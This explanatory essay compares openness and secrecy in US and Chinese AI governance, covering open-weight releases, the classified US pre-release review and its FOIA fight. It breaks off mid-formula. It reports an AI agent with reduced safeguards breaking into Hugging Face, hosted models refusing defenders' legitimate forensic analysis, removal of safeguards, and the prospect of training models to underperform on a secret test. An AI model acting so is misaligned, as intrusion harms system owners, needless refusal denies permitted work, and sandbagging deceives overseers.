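# Openness and secrecy in how the United States and China govern AI

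## What can be open or secret in AI governance

The United States and China develop most of the world's strongest AI models. Both governments try to keep some control over them by writing rules for developers, testing what models can do, restricting exports, and occasionally issuing an order to a single company. They do only some of this in public. Models also differ in openness. Anyone can download several of the best Chinese models, while the developers of the best American ones keep them on their own machines. Secrecy matters because companies can't follow rules they haven't seen, and governments that know little about a rival's models have to guess what those models can do.

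### Weights, and what an outsider gets

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a score for each possible next piece of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time so that the model better predicts its training text. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) calls them the parameters that define a model's behaviour. Training takes enormous computing power and produces a file containing the weights. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). At one byte each, they would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

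With a closed model, the developer keeps that file to itself. Most people use such a model as a hosted service, through a website, an app or a programming interface. They can test how it responds and read what the developer chooses to publish about it, but they cannot look inside to see how it reached an answer, and they cannot be sure whether the model has changed from one day to the next. The developer can see the traffic and cut a user off. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes release as a gradient. The most closed models are those that nobody outside the organisation can use, and outsiders know only what the company announces or lets slip about them.

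Even a hosted service exposes useful training material, because rivals can collect its answers in bulk and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them and change them, and the developer cannot take back the downloaded copies. Users can keep their data on their own computers and test the model as often as they like without asking permission. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on data they choose, and researchers can watch its internal activity while it runs.

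The legal terms for using a model vary by licence. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Alibaba limited some variants of its 2024 model Qwen 2.5 to research, but released its 2025 successor, Qwen3, under a licence that allows nearly any use. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 added the condition that any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must credit the model. It is doubtful how well such terms control use in practice. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that people in China used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes although the licence forbade it.

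The download does not reveal how the developer made the model. Without the training code and data, an outsider cannot rebuild it from scratch and may not be able to tell where its abilities came from. The dispute over Kimi K3 is an example. In July 2026 the Trump administration accused its developer, Moonshot, of distilling American models. Moonshot denied it, and GZERO Media reported that several AI researchers doubted the accusation was technically plausible. The published weights alone are unlikely to settle the dispute, because they include no record of the training text.

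An open-source model, in the strict sense, would come with that record. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has written one for AI as well. Under it a developer must publish three things:

- the weights;
- the complete code for training and running the system;
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system".

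The developer does not have to release the data itself. If some of it cannot be shared, a full description is enough, covering where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. For data that others can obtain, including for a fee, the developer must list where to get it. With this information, an outsider could at least begin to check whether the data included another company's outputs.

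Few developers go that far. Meinhardt and colleagues profile four leading Chinese model families and list the weights, architecture and code of each as open, but not the training data. People also use the terms "open source" and "open-weight" loosely. The article on Kimi K3 calls the model open-weight, but the photo caption calls it the world's largest open-source model. Official Chinese texts often use "open source" for models that are only open-weight. When a politician in Washington or Beijing praises open-source AI, it is usually safest to assume that only the weights are open.

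### The bodies that make and apply the rules

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, tests AI for the US government. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, according to its parent institute, NIST, in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. That page's title is the unit's new name. President Trump has directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

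The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence, decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models" under the June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). These models are subject to a voluntary federal review before release. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, including the October 2022 controls on the most powerful chips for training language models.

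The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main regulator of AI services offered to the public. Providers register through a procedure called filing (*beian*), which works as an approval for public generative AI services. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers controls on technology exports, which would include China's proposed export licences. The national standards committee TC260 drafts technical standards for cybersecurity, including standards for generative AI services.

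### Models, rules, results and reasons

Arguments about openness in AI are mostly about models. A country can also publish or withhold its rules, the results of its tests and filings, and its reasons for particular decisions. It can decide separately whether to disclose each of these.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model built to reason step by step, is a clear example of an openly released model. Its developer published the weights in January 2025 under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, modify and share the model.

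Rules often depend on a threshold, and a government can publish the rule while keeping the threshold secret. The Biden administration's 2023 order on AI singled out models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, a figure that any developer could compare with its own training run. Because the figure was public, people could also argue that it measured the wrong thing, and *The White House's plan for open models*, in the newsletter Interconnects, notes a good deal of such criticism. The 2026 order is also public, but its threshold for a covered frontier model is classified.

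An agency can publish how it tests AI models but keep the results secret. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and NIST announced the findings on its news page. By November the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had been asking since August why it no longer released reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. CAISI still issues guidance, and NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on its draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives to someone attempting a task. With China's filings, too, a regulator can publish the whole file, only a list of approved services, or nothing.

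The reasons for a government's decision can also be open or secret. On June 12, 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to pull its two most powerful models from the market, as Lee (2026) recounts in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The decision was public, but people outside the government argued about the reasons for it. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described a chaotic ban on foreigners' use of one model, Claude Fable 5, and wrote that many questions remained. One commentator, in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, suspected that officials were not very worried about the model and were pursuing an older feud with the company. This guess about motive is hard to test without the government's own account of its reasoning.

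A government's reasons for its decisions matter most where there are few written rules. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter described American policy as a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. If that is right, companies have to infer what the government will tolerate mostly from its past decisions, which are a poor guide without the reasoning behind them.

### How the contrast arose

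American laboratories used to publish more than they do now. OpenAI held back the full version of its model GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it that November. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only as a hosted service. In March 2023 it published a technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing both competition and safety.

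Meta, by contrast, gave outsiders the weights of its Llama models in 2023. Chinese laboratories were then rushing to compete with ChatGPT, and many of them built their first models on Llama, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. American weights therefore helped China catch up for a while.

DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, upset this arrangement when it released R1 on January 20, 2025. Investors had not expected a Chinese laboratory to get so close so cheaply, and the chipmaker Nvidia had the largest one-day loss in market value in US stock market history. A month earlier, DeepSeek had limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its previous model, V3. R1's permissive terms put pressure on competitors to follow. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's most outspoken advocates of proprietary models, released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models that June.

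Both governments endorsed open models the next month, three days apart. The White House published America's AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025; AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the text. According to the plan, startups can build on open models without depending on a closed provider, and many businesses and government offices hold data too sensitive to send to one. Academic researchers also need the weights, and often the training data, to run rigorous experiments. The plan also calls for the United States to have leading open models "founded on American values", because open models could become global standards.

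The measures are milder than the argument. The White House proposed to make computing power easier for startups and academics to buy, for instance through spot and forward markets like those for commodities, and to encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models. It let developers decide whether to release a model. In the same plan, it told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the evaluations "as appropriate", which allows it to withhold them.

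China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) was released on July 26 at a conference on AI governance and is available from the country's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The fifth of its thirteen points deals with openness. It calls for cross-border open-source communities, secure platforms to host them, safety guidelines for them, and the sharing of technical documentation. It also calls for an open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources". The plan does not define "non-sensitive" and never uses the word "weights", so Beijing could hold back a particular model without violating it. Meinhardt and colleagues also read the plan as diplomacy, an implicit contrast with American export controls and closed models.

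This continued China's existing policy, since its 2017 national AI plan had already championed open source, but it was a change of direction for the United States, as Daniels and Dohmen (2026) argue in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*. They add that the two plans differ in approach and detail. Neither plan requires anyone to release anything.

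In April 2026 Anthropic became much more secretive. It announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find highly complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them, but gave access only to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that the model had found thousands of such flaws. China's government continued to support openness in public. An action plan of July 17, 2026, summarised in the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), again promotes open-source development, and President Xi Jinping argued the same month that China's more open approach was a fairer alternative to closed American models.

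### The claim to test

Xi's argument goes against the much more familiar view that America is open and China is secretive. On that view, American agencies publish their rules and explain their decisions under pressure from courts, Congress and the press, while Chinese officials decide in secret what the public may use. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, describes China in similar terms, saying that the state has a veto over which AI products its citizens can reach and what those products may say.

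Testing whether the United States is more open than China requires separate comparisons of how much each makes public of its models, rules, test results and reasons, since the United States could be more open in some of these areas and not others. It also matters who withholds the information. Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview, whereas the federal government chose to classify the threshold for its review, so counting both as American secrecy would mix a company's decision with a state's. The same distinction matters in China, where DeepSeek appears to have built its early success with little or no direct state support.

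## What a regulator gains and loses when weights are published

Most AI policy assumes that a few companies run the strongest models on their own servers, and that a government can act through those companies. Clark (2026) argues in *Import AI 465* that publishing the weights of models like Kimi K3 completely changes this. Clark has an interest in the argument because he co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the assumption he describes is real. When the Trump administration forced Anthropic to pull two models in June 2026, Anthropic could cut off everyone's access because the models ran on its own servers. Moonshot couldn't do that with Kimi K3 today, even if Beijing or Washington ordered it to, because other people have copies of the weights.

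### What is left of the usual controls

A regulator or developer can act on a closed model before its release and at any time afterwards. When a model's weights are published, both lose most of their opportunities to act after release as soon as someone downloads a copy.

| Point of control | Closed model | Once others have the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Testers examine the model that the public will use | Still possible, but users can change the model afterwards |
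| Safeguards | The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests and filters the traffic | Filters work only on hosted copies, and users can remove refusals from their own |
| Monitoring and banning | The developer sees the traffic and can close accounts | Only companies that host the model can do this, and only for their own customers |
| Correcting faults | The developer fixes the model for everyone at once | The developer can publish a new version, but old copies keep the fault |
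| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | Impossible for downloaded copies |

Publishing weights weakens testing before release less than it weakens a regulator's other tools, provided the tester gets the model in time. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16, 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, according to Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). In between, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, examined K3's hacking ability with CAISI and published a *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A developer can still withhold the weights after a bad result at that stage, but once they are published, the result can only be used to warn defenders. Neither government had the power to stop a Beijing company, and the federal review the United States set up in June excludes open models.

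The tester also has a harder job, because people will use altered versions of the model. Some users will remove its safeguards on purpose, and others will weaken them by accident while fine-tuning the model for something else. Özcan and colleagues cite research on this accidental weakening, which standard tests often missed.

Publishing a model's weights makes the developer's earlier choices more important. In October 2026 Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* in The Indian Express. Leaving data out of training is harder to undo than adding a filter, but the drop was modest, and K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than its predecessor. The scores also cover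 only the model as Moonshot built it, so a regulator can't use them to judge what someone else could train it to do.

Some control moves to other companies. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, so most users will rent it from a company with a data centre. That company can check who its customers are, limit how much they use and watch for abuse. The law can also reach large businesses that build an open model into a product. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points to the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, under which companies that sell or substantially modify defective software can be liable even if they were not at fault. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

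Regulators can also control chips, since a model can't run without them. Gomes favours chips that would keep a signed record of large training runs and lose some of their capability if their owner failed to check in with a licensing authority. Nobody has built such a system at scale, and the chips already in use would keep working without it. People also evade the existing controls. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

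All of these measures work best on large, visible users. Someone running a small model on a home computer doesn't need a host or a data centre. National borders also limit these measures. As Commey observes, China's rules for AI services give it no power over copies abroad, and American chip controls may slow the training of the next Chinese model but cannot affect one that is already public.

### What outsiders can check for themselves

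In return, the regulator can test the model without asking anyone, and others can repeat the test. If two teams get different results from a hosted model, they may not know whether one of them made a mistake or the model changed in between. With the weights, both teams can keep the same file and run the same test on it years later. The developer can't cut off a tester whose findings it dislikes. Some research is possible only this way, including part of the work of AISI's own Model Transparency team, as the institute notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

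Published weights matter a good deal between rivals. American and Chinese agencies can each examine the other country's published models in their own buildings, without having to trust the other side's account or send it the test questions.

A regulator still can't learn from the weights who is running the model or how they have changed it. Test scores are also harder to interpret without a record of the training data, because the model may have memorised a public test's questions and answers if the training text included them. In October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis revised its main index to give 60% of the weight to private questions or hidden answers. The gap between the best open model and the leading model grew from 3 points to 12, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. Memorised answers probably explain part of the increase, but the company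 also gave more weight to long practical tasks, and points on the old and new scales aren't strictly comparable.

### How far behind the downloadable models are

The capability lag between closed and open models is the nearest thing to a measure of how much time withholding a model can gain. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the lag in hacking ability was four to seven months. It matched the leading open models with closed models that performed about as well, then counted the months between their release dates.

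The first of its two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or breaking cryptography. The tasks ranged from some suited to a technically minded beginner to eight that would normally need ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model five months older.

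In the second test, the models attacked a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was a little under seven months older. The headline range of four to seven months understates how far behind DeepSeek V4 Pro was on this network, since it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier itself.

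In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks, because it has only a few networks and they had no active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. But it did not claim that open models would soon match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made that April.

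Barry's later estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is at the upper end of the range. Using an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Since the two organisations used different tests, this does not establish that the gap has widened since July. The closed models have certainly improved, however. On December 1, 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists some large caveats: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the attackers a better starting position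 than intended.

The lag looks shorter in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on the day its weights came out and counted the days since a public closed model had first scored as well. The lag was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and it had grown to 93 by December 3 because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI has put the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggests the gap could grow to up to nine months for Chinese models if Chinese labs lose access to rented chips and closed-model developers block distillation.

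All these figures are measured from public releases, so they leave out stronger models that laboratories have not released. The same lead in months also means a larger gap in capability when progress is fast. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). At that rate, a model two months ahead can handle tasks about 1.3 times as long, and a model seven months ahead can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

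### Whom withholding delays

Before a model's weights are published, a state agency or criminal group may steal them, distil the hosted model or buy access through a middleman, but a volunteer who maintains a piece of software probably can't. Commey's mathematical model of this difference has three groups: sophisticated attackers, defenders spread over many organisations, and opportunistic attackers who use whatever is easy to get.

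If the developer withholds its model, sophisticated attackers obtain an adequate substitute at a rate λ_S and defenders at a rate λ_D. The average wait is 1/λ, and the chance that a group has a substitute by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). Having access sooner is worth more than having it later, so Commey discounts the future at a rate ρ. Access from time T onwards is then worth e^(−ρT)/ρ, and averaging over all the possible waits gives

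A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

A rises with λ, so withholding gives attackers an advantage over defenders exactly when attackers find substitutes faster (λ_S > λ_D). Immediate release would give both groups access at once. By time t, it would add q·e^(−λt) to a group's expected capability, where q is how useful the model is to that group and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still be waiting without release.

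A developer can also give selected defenders the model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If they put protections in place at a rate μ, and the developer plans to publish the weights at time τ, the chance that they finish before both the attackers and the publication is

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

These formulas depend on some strong assumptions:

- The developer keeps to the policy it announced.
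- Each group's rate stays constant, and no single event helps both groups at once.
- A group either has an adequate substitute or has nothing; a partly useful one doesn't count.
- Someone else supplies the value of avoiding a catastrophe, because the model cannot work it out.

Suppose a developer withholds a model that is good at hacking, and the best downloadable substitute is two months behind. If everyone could use the substitute on the day it came out, withholding would delay attackers and defenders by the same two months. But small organisations need time to find the money, machines and staff. If that takes six months, an invented figure, attackers wait two months on average and small defenders eight. If the substitute is seven months behind, they wait seven and thirteen. Suppose also that the selected defenders have a head start of six months and Commey's illustrative rate of 2.5 a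 year, or 4.8 months on average.

| Six months after the developer finishes the model | Substitute two months behind | Substitute seven months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that attackers have a substitute | 95% | 58% |
| Chance that small defenders have one | 53% | 37% |
| Access that immediate release would add for attackers | 5 points | 42 points |
| Access that it would add for small defenders | 47 points | 63 points |
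| Chance that selected defenders finished first | 29% | 52% |

With the two-month lag, withholding the weights keeps almost nothing from sophisticated attackers after half a year, while nearly half of the small defenders still lack a comparable model. With the seven-month lag, withholding holds back a substantial share of the attackers, and the selected defenders have about an even chance of finishing in time. Attackers are faster than small defenders under both lags, so the condition λ_S > λ_D can't distinguish the two cases, and the size of the delay has to be considered as well.

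The example is only an illustration. Commey warns that the lag between release dates is not the time any particular group needs, and nobody has measured the rates. The model also rules out events that help everyone at once, such as the publication of a rival's weights. The table omits opportunistic attackers, who would get most of the benefit of an early release because they have few other routes.

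Adding them, along with the benefits of wide access and the drawback of never being able to recall the weights, can reverse the ranking. With Commey's illustrative numbers, the best policy was to give defenders the model first and publish it later, which scored slightly higher than publishing at once with safeguards. Safeguards help in this analysis even if they can be removed, because they deter casual misusers. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, immediate release with safeguards came first in 43.6% and permanent control in 18.3%, but permanent control's share rose to 32.3% when Commey let the inputs vary more widely. These percentages reflect the choice of inputs and are little guide to how often each policy would be right in practice.

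### Can restriction make things less safe?

In at least one case, controls on hosted models hindered defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. OpenAI later traced the attack mainly to an internal research model it was testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. They first tried hosted models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. They finished the job with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. Commey, who recounts the episode, cautions that it does not show how often hosted models refuse such work. A developer could also address the problem without publishing weights, by giving identified emergency responders special access.

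Gomes notes that few countries can train a leading model, and only 30 have public cloud regions with the necessary chips. If governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to use unapproved tools, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to suppliers outside Western rules. Regulators would then see less of how people use AI. Closing the weights would not remove the weakness in safeguards either, since researchers have also undone a closed model's safety training through its developer's fine-tuning service.

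The evidence for this displacement is indirect. Gomes cites chip smuggling and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Both show people getting around restrictions, but on chips and office software rather than model weights. Neither compares harm with and without published weights. The point about fine-tuning is sound but incomplete, because the developer of a closed model can shut down the service or ban the customer.

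Gomes concedes that restrictions can reduce real risks, particularly from extreme capabilities, but does not address the fact that nobody can recall a published model. AISI describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible, whereas a developer that has withheld a model for too long can still publish it. The danger can also grow after publication, even though the weights stay the same, because people build better tools around the model and spend more on running it. Special chips would not solve this for many years, because older chips could still run the published weights.

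The irreversibility of publishing weights matters most when a model is well ahead of anything people can already download. If an equally good model is already public, it stays available even if a laboratory withholds its own. Withholding also doesn't reduce the abilities of a rival state that has an adequate model of its own, so the case for restriction then has to rest on everyone else who might misuse the model. China's best published models are about three months behind the best American ones in general ability and six or seven months behind in hacking, so an American laboratory that published its strongest weights today would give away a lead that it could not take back.

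## The secret US review of unreleased models

A laboratory that keeps its weights private can let the government examine a model before anyone else uses it. Since June 2, 2026, the United States has had an official procedure for this under Executive Order 14409. A legal note on Mondaq attributes the order to the hacking ability of models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. The order was a marked change for an administration that had revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day. The new order is public, but the rules officials wrote under it are secret.

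### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order, which is printed in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to produce two things. One was a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how good AI models are at hacking and to set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The other was a voluntary framework, through which a developer can:

- ask whether a model still in development counts as covered;
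- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The NSA director decides which models are covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency and others from the Department of War. The Commerce Department was consulted on the system's design, through CAISI's parent institute, but is not listed among those consulted on this decision. The benchmark deals only with hacking, and Section 3 does not mention biological weapons or models that escape their developers' control.

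The 30 days come before the release to partners, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners may then have the model to themselves. The public could therefore wait much longer than a month.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

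Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order does not classify the framework, but the order does not require anyone to publish it either.

### One model in the process

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review, and he called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The table traces Astra through the steps in the order.

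| Step | What the public can learn |
|---|---|
| OpenAI asks whether Astra is covered | That developers can ask; the test and the threshold are classified |
| The NSA director decides | Who makes the decision; nobody has to announce it |
| Officials examine the model | The 30-day limit, and Altman's statement that OpenAI submitted Astra; nobody has to publish dates or findings |
| OpenAI and the government choose trusted partners | That such partners exist; the government withholds their names |
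| OpenAI releases the model | The release itself; nobody has to explain whether the review changed anything |

OpenAI chose to disclose that Astra entered the review, and the public knows only for that reason. CBS News notes that neither the companies nor the administration has to disclose even who took part. Outsiders can't tell whether the examiners found nothing, found a problem that OpenAI then fixed, or ran out of time.

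The UK's AI Security Institute published the results of its hacking tests on GPT-6 Astra, so a government can evidently report how well a model hacks without revealing how to carry out the attack.

### What the administration has withheld

CAISI's reports were the first to stop. De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. The account is second-hand, but it fits the Associated Press's later report that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The halt was not complete, since CAISI took part in an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 published in July.

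The framework was never secret from the largest companies. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cyber policy in the White House, reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which returned joint edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *White House Moves Toward Voluntary AI Model Review Framework* (2026). On August 3 an unnamed White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but would not describe it. The Next Web quoted the official as saying that something being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

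Staff from the White House and the companies went through the final version the next day. The companies at the meeting agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but the public and much of the industry still did not know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were.

Five Democratic senators asked for an unclassified explanation on August 3. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right urged the White House to publish its AI framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

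Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, requested records from four federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued them on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants, the criteria for access and the legal authority for the system. It does not seek the classified benchmark or thresholds.

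The parties reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. ONCD's October 30 letter, which covered all four agencies, listed 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. Protect Democracy posted the letter online with an index in which the government must describe each withheld record and give a legal ground for withholding it. The details below come from a summary, Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

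| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI laboratories naming partners cleared for early access, June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects national security information, and Exemption 3 protects information kept secret by another law, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information. The government argues that it drew the partners' names from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. Exemption 5 covers several privileges, including those for internal deliberation, legal advice and communications with the president.

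Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information, so its use for the framework is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the document later, or it may contain some classified passages. If only some passages are classified, one would expect officials to release the rest, but the letter claims that no part can be separated out.

Exemption 5 also fits the framework poorly. The deliberative process privilege normally protects advice given before a decision, so it suits the draft order better than a finished framework that agencies now apply. But the presidential communications privilege can cover final documents, so the government may still have an argument for withholding the framework.

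According to the index, officials were clearing partners by June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, so the selection began before the final rules existed. The only record the government offered on its legal authority is a draft of the order from May. By November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

### What leaked

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed on the August meetings who spoke to reporters anonymously. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". If the report is right, even a company that has read the framework may not know whether its model is covered.

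The same sources said that the framework excludes open models and should not be read as restricting them after release. The executive order has no such exclusion. Its definition depends on hacking ability, and Section 3(c) mentions the "publication" of models as well as their release.

The review excludes open-weight models, whose release nobody can undo. This probably matters little for now, because the best American open model is about six months behind the leading closed ones, and a Chinese laboratory would have little reason to join a voluntary American programme. But an American company could apparently publish the weights of a frontier model without any review. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that open models came up in the meetings and that staff from Nvidia, whose chief executive advocates open-source AI, took part. The reasons for the exclusion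 are not public.

According to the leaks, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access to it and log in detail who used it. Officials from several offices would conduct the review. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Test results from an early version could be misleading, because further training might make the model better at hacking or change its safeguards.

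These details come from several sources, but they describe the framework as it stood in August. Because the text is secret, readers can't check whether the sources remembered it correctly or whether officials have revised it since.

### The case for secrecy

TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information. The October letter goes further, warning that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Neither the White House nor the letter explains the danger in much detail, but parts of the argument are strong.

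A realistic hacking test needs software with real weaknesses and a record of how to exploit them. If the NSA built its test around unpatched flaws, publishing it would show attackers how to exploit them. Even a general description could reveal which flaws the agency knows about.

Companies that had seen the test could also train a model on the answers. A company might prefer a low score on this test, to keep its model below the threshold, and could train the model to fail the known tasks while remaining good at others.

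Commercial secrets also matter. A company may refuse to hand over an unreleased model if it expects its plans or customers to become public. A list of the banks and utilities with early access would help its competitors and perhaps thieves. The framework is also supposed to set security rules for the models the government holds, and those rules would be useful to thieves too.

These reasons justify hiding the test questions, the security arrangements and probably some of the partners' names. They are much less convincing as reasons to hide the ordinary procedure, such as how a developer applies, when the 30 days begin, or what happens if officials and the company disagree. The secrecy also does little to stop companies from preparing, because the companies most likely to build a covered model, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, edited the draft. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework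 is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Smaller companies have to guess whether the rules apply to them.

The review's secrecy also hinders safety researchers. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. Protect Democracy argues that researchers working on this kind of failure cannot know whether the federal review tests for it, or whether the fixes they recommend conflict with federal requirements. The group is a party to the lawsuit and so has a strong reason to stress the harm, but two teams can easily spend months on the same test if one of them is not allowed to mention it.

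### Publishing the threshold and hiding the test

De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable and that some of its technical detail should be classified. She proposes publishing the conditions that trigger a review and keeping the test methods secret, as American export controls did for encryption. For decades those rules stated key lengths in bits, so a company could work out its obligations from its product's key length, while how the government assessed the product stayed classified.

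The comparison is helpful up to a point, but an AI model's hacking ability, unlike a key length, can't be read off the design and has to be tested. If the government published the required score but kept the test secret, developers still couldn't tell whether their models would reach it.

Training compute is closer to a key length because a developer can calculate it in advance. A common rule of thumb is

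C ≈ 6 × N × D,

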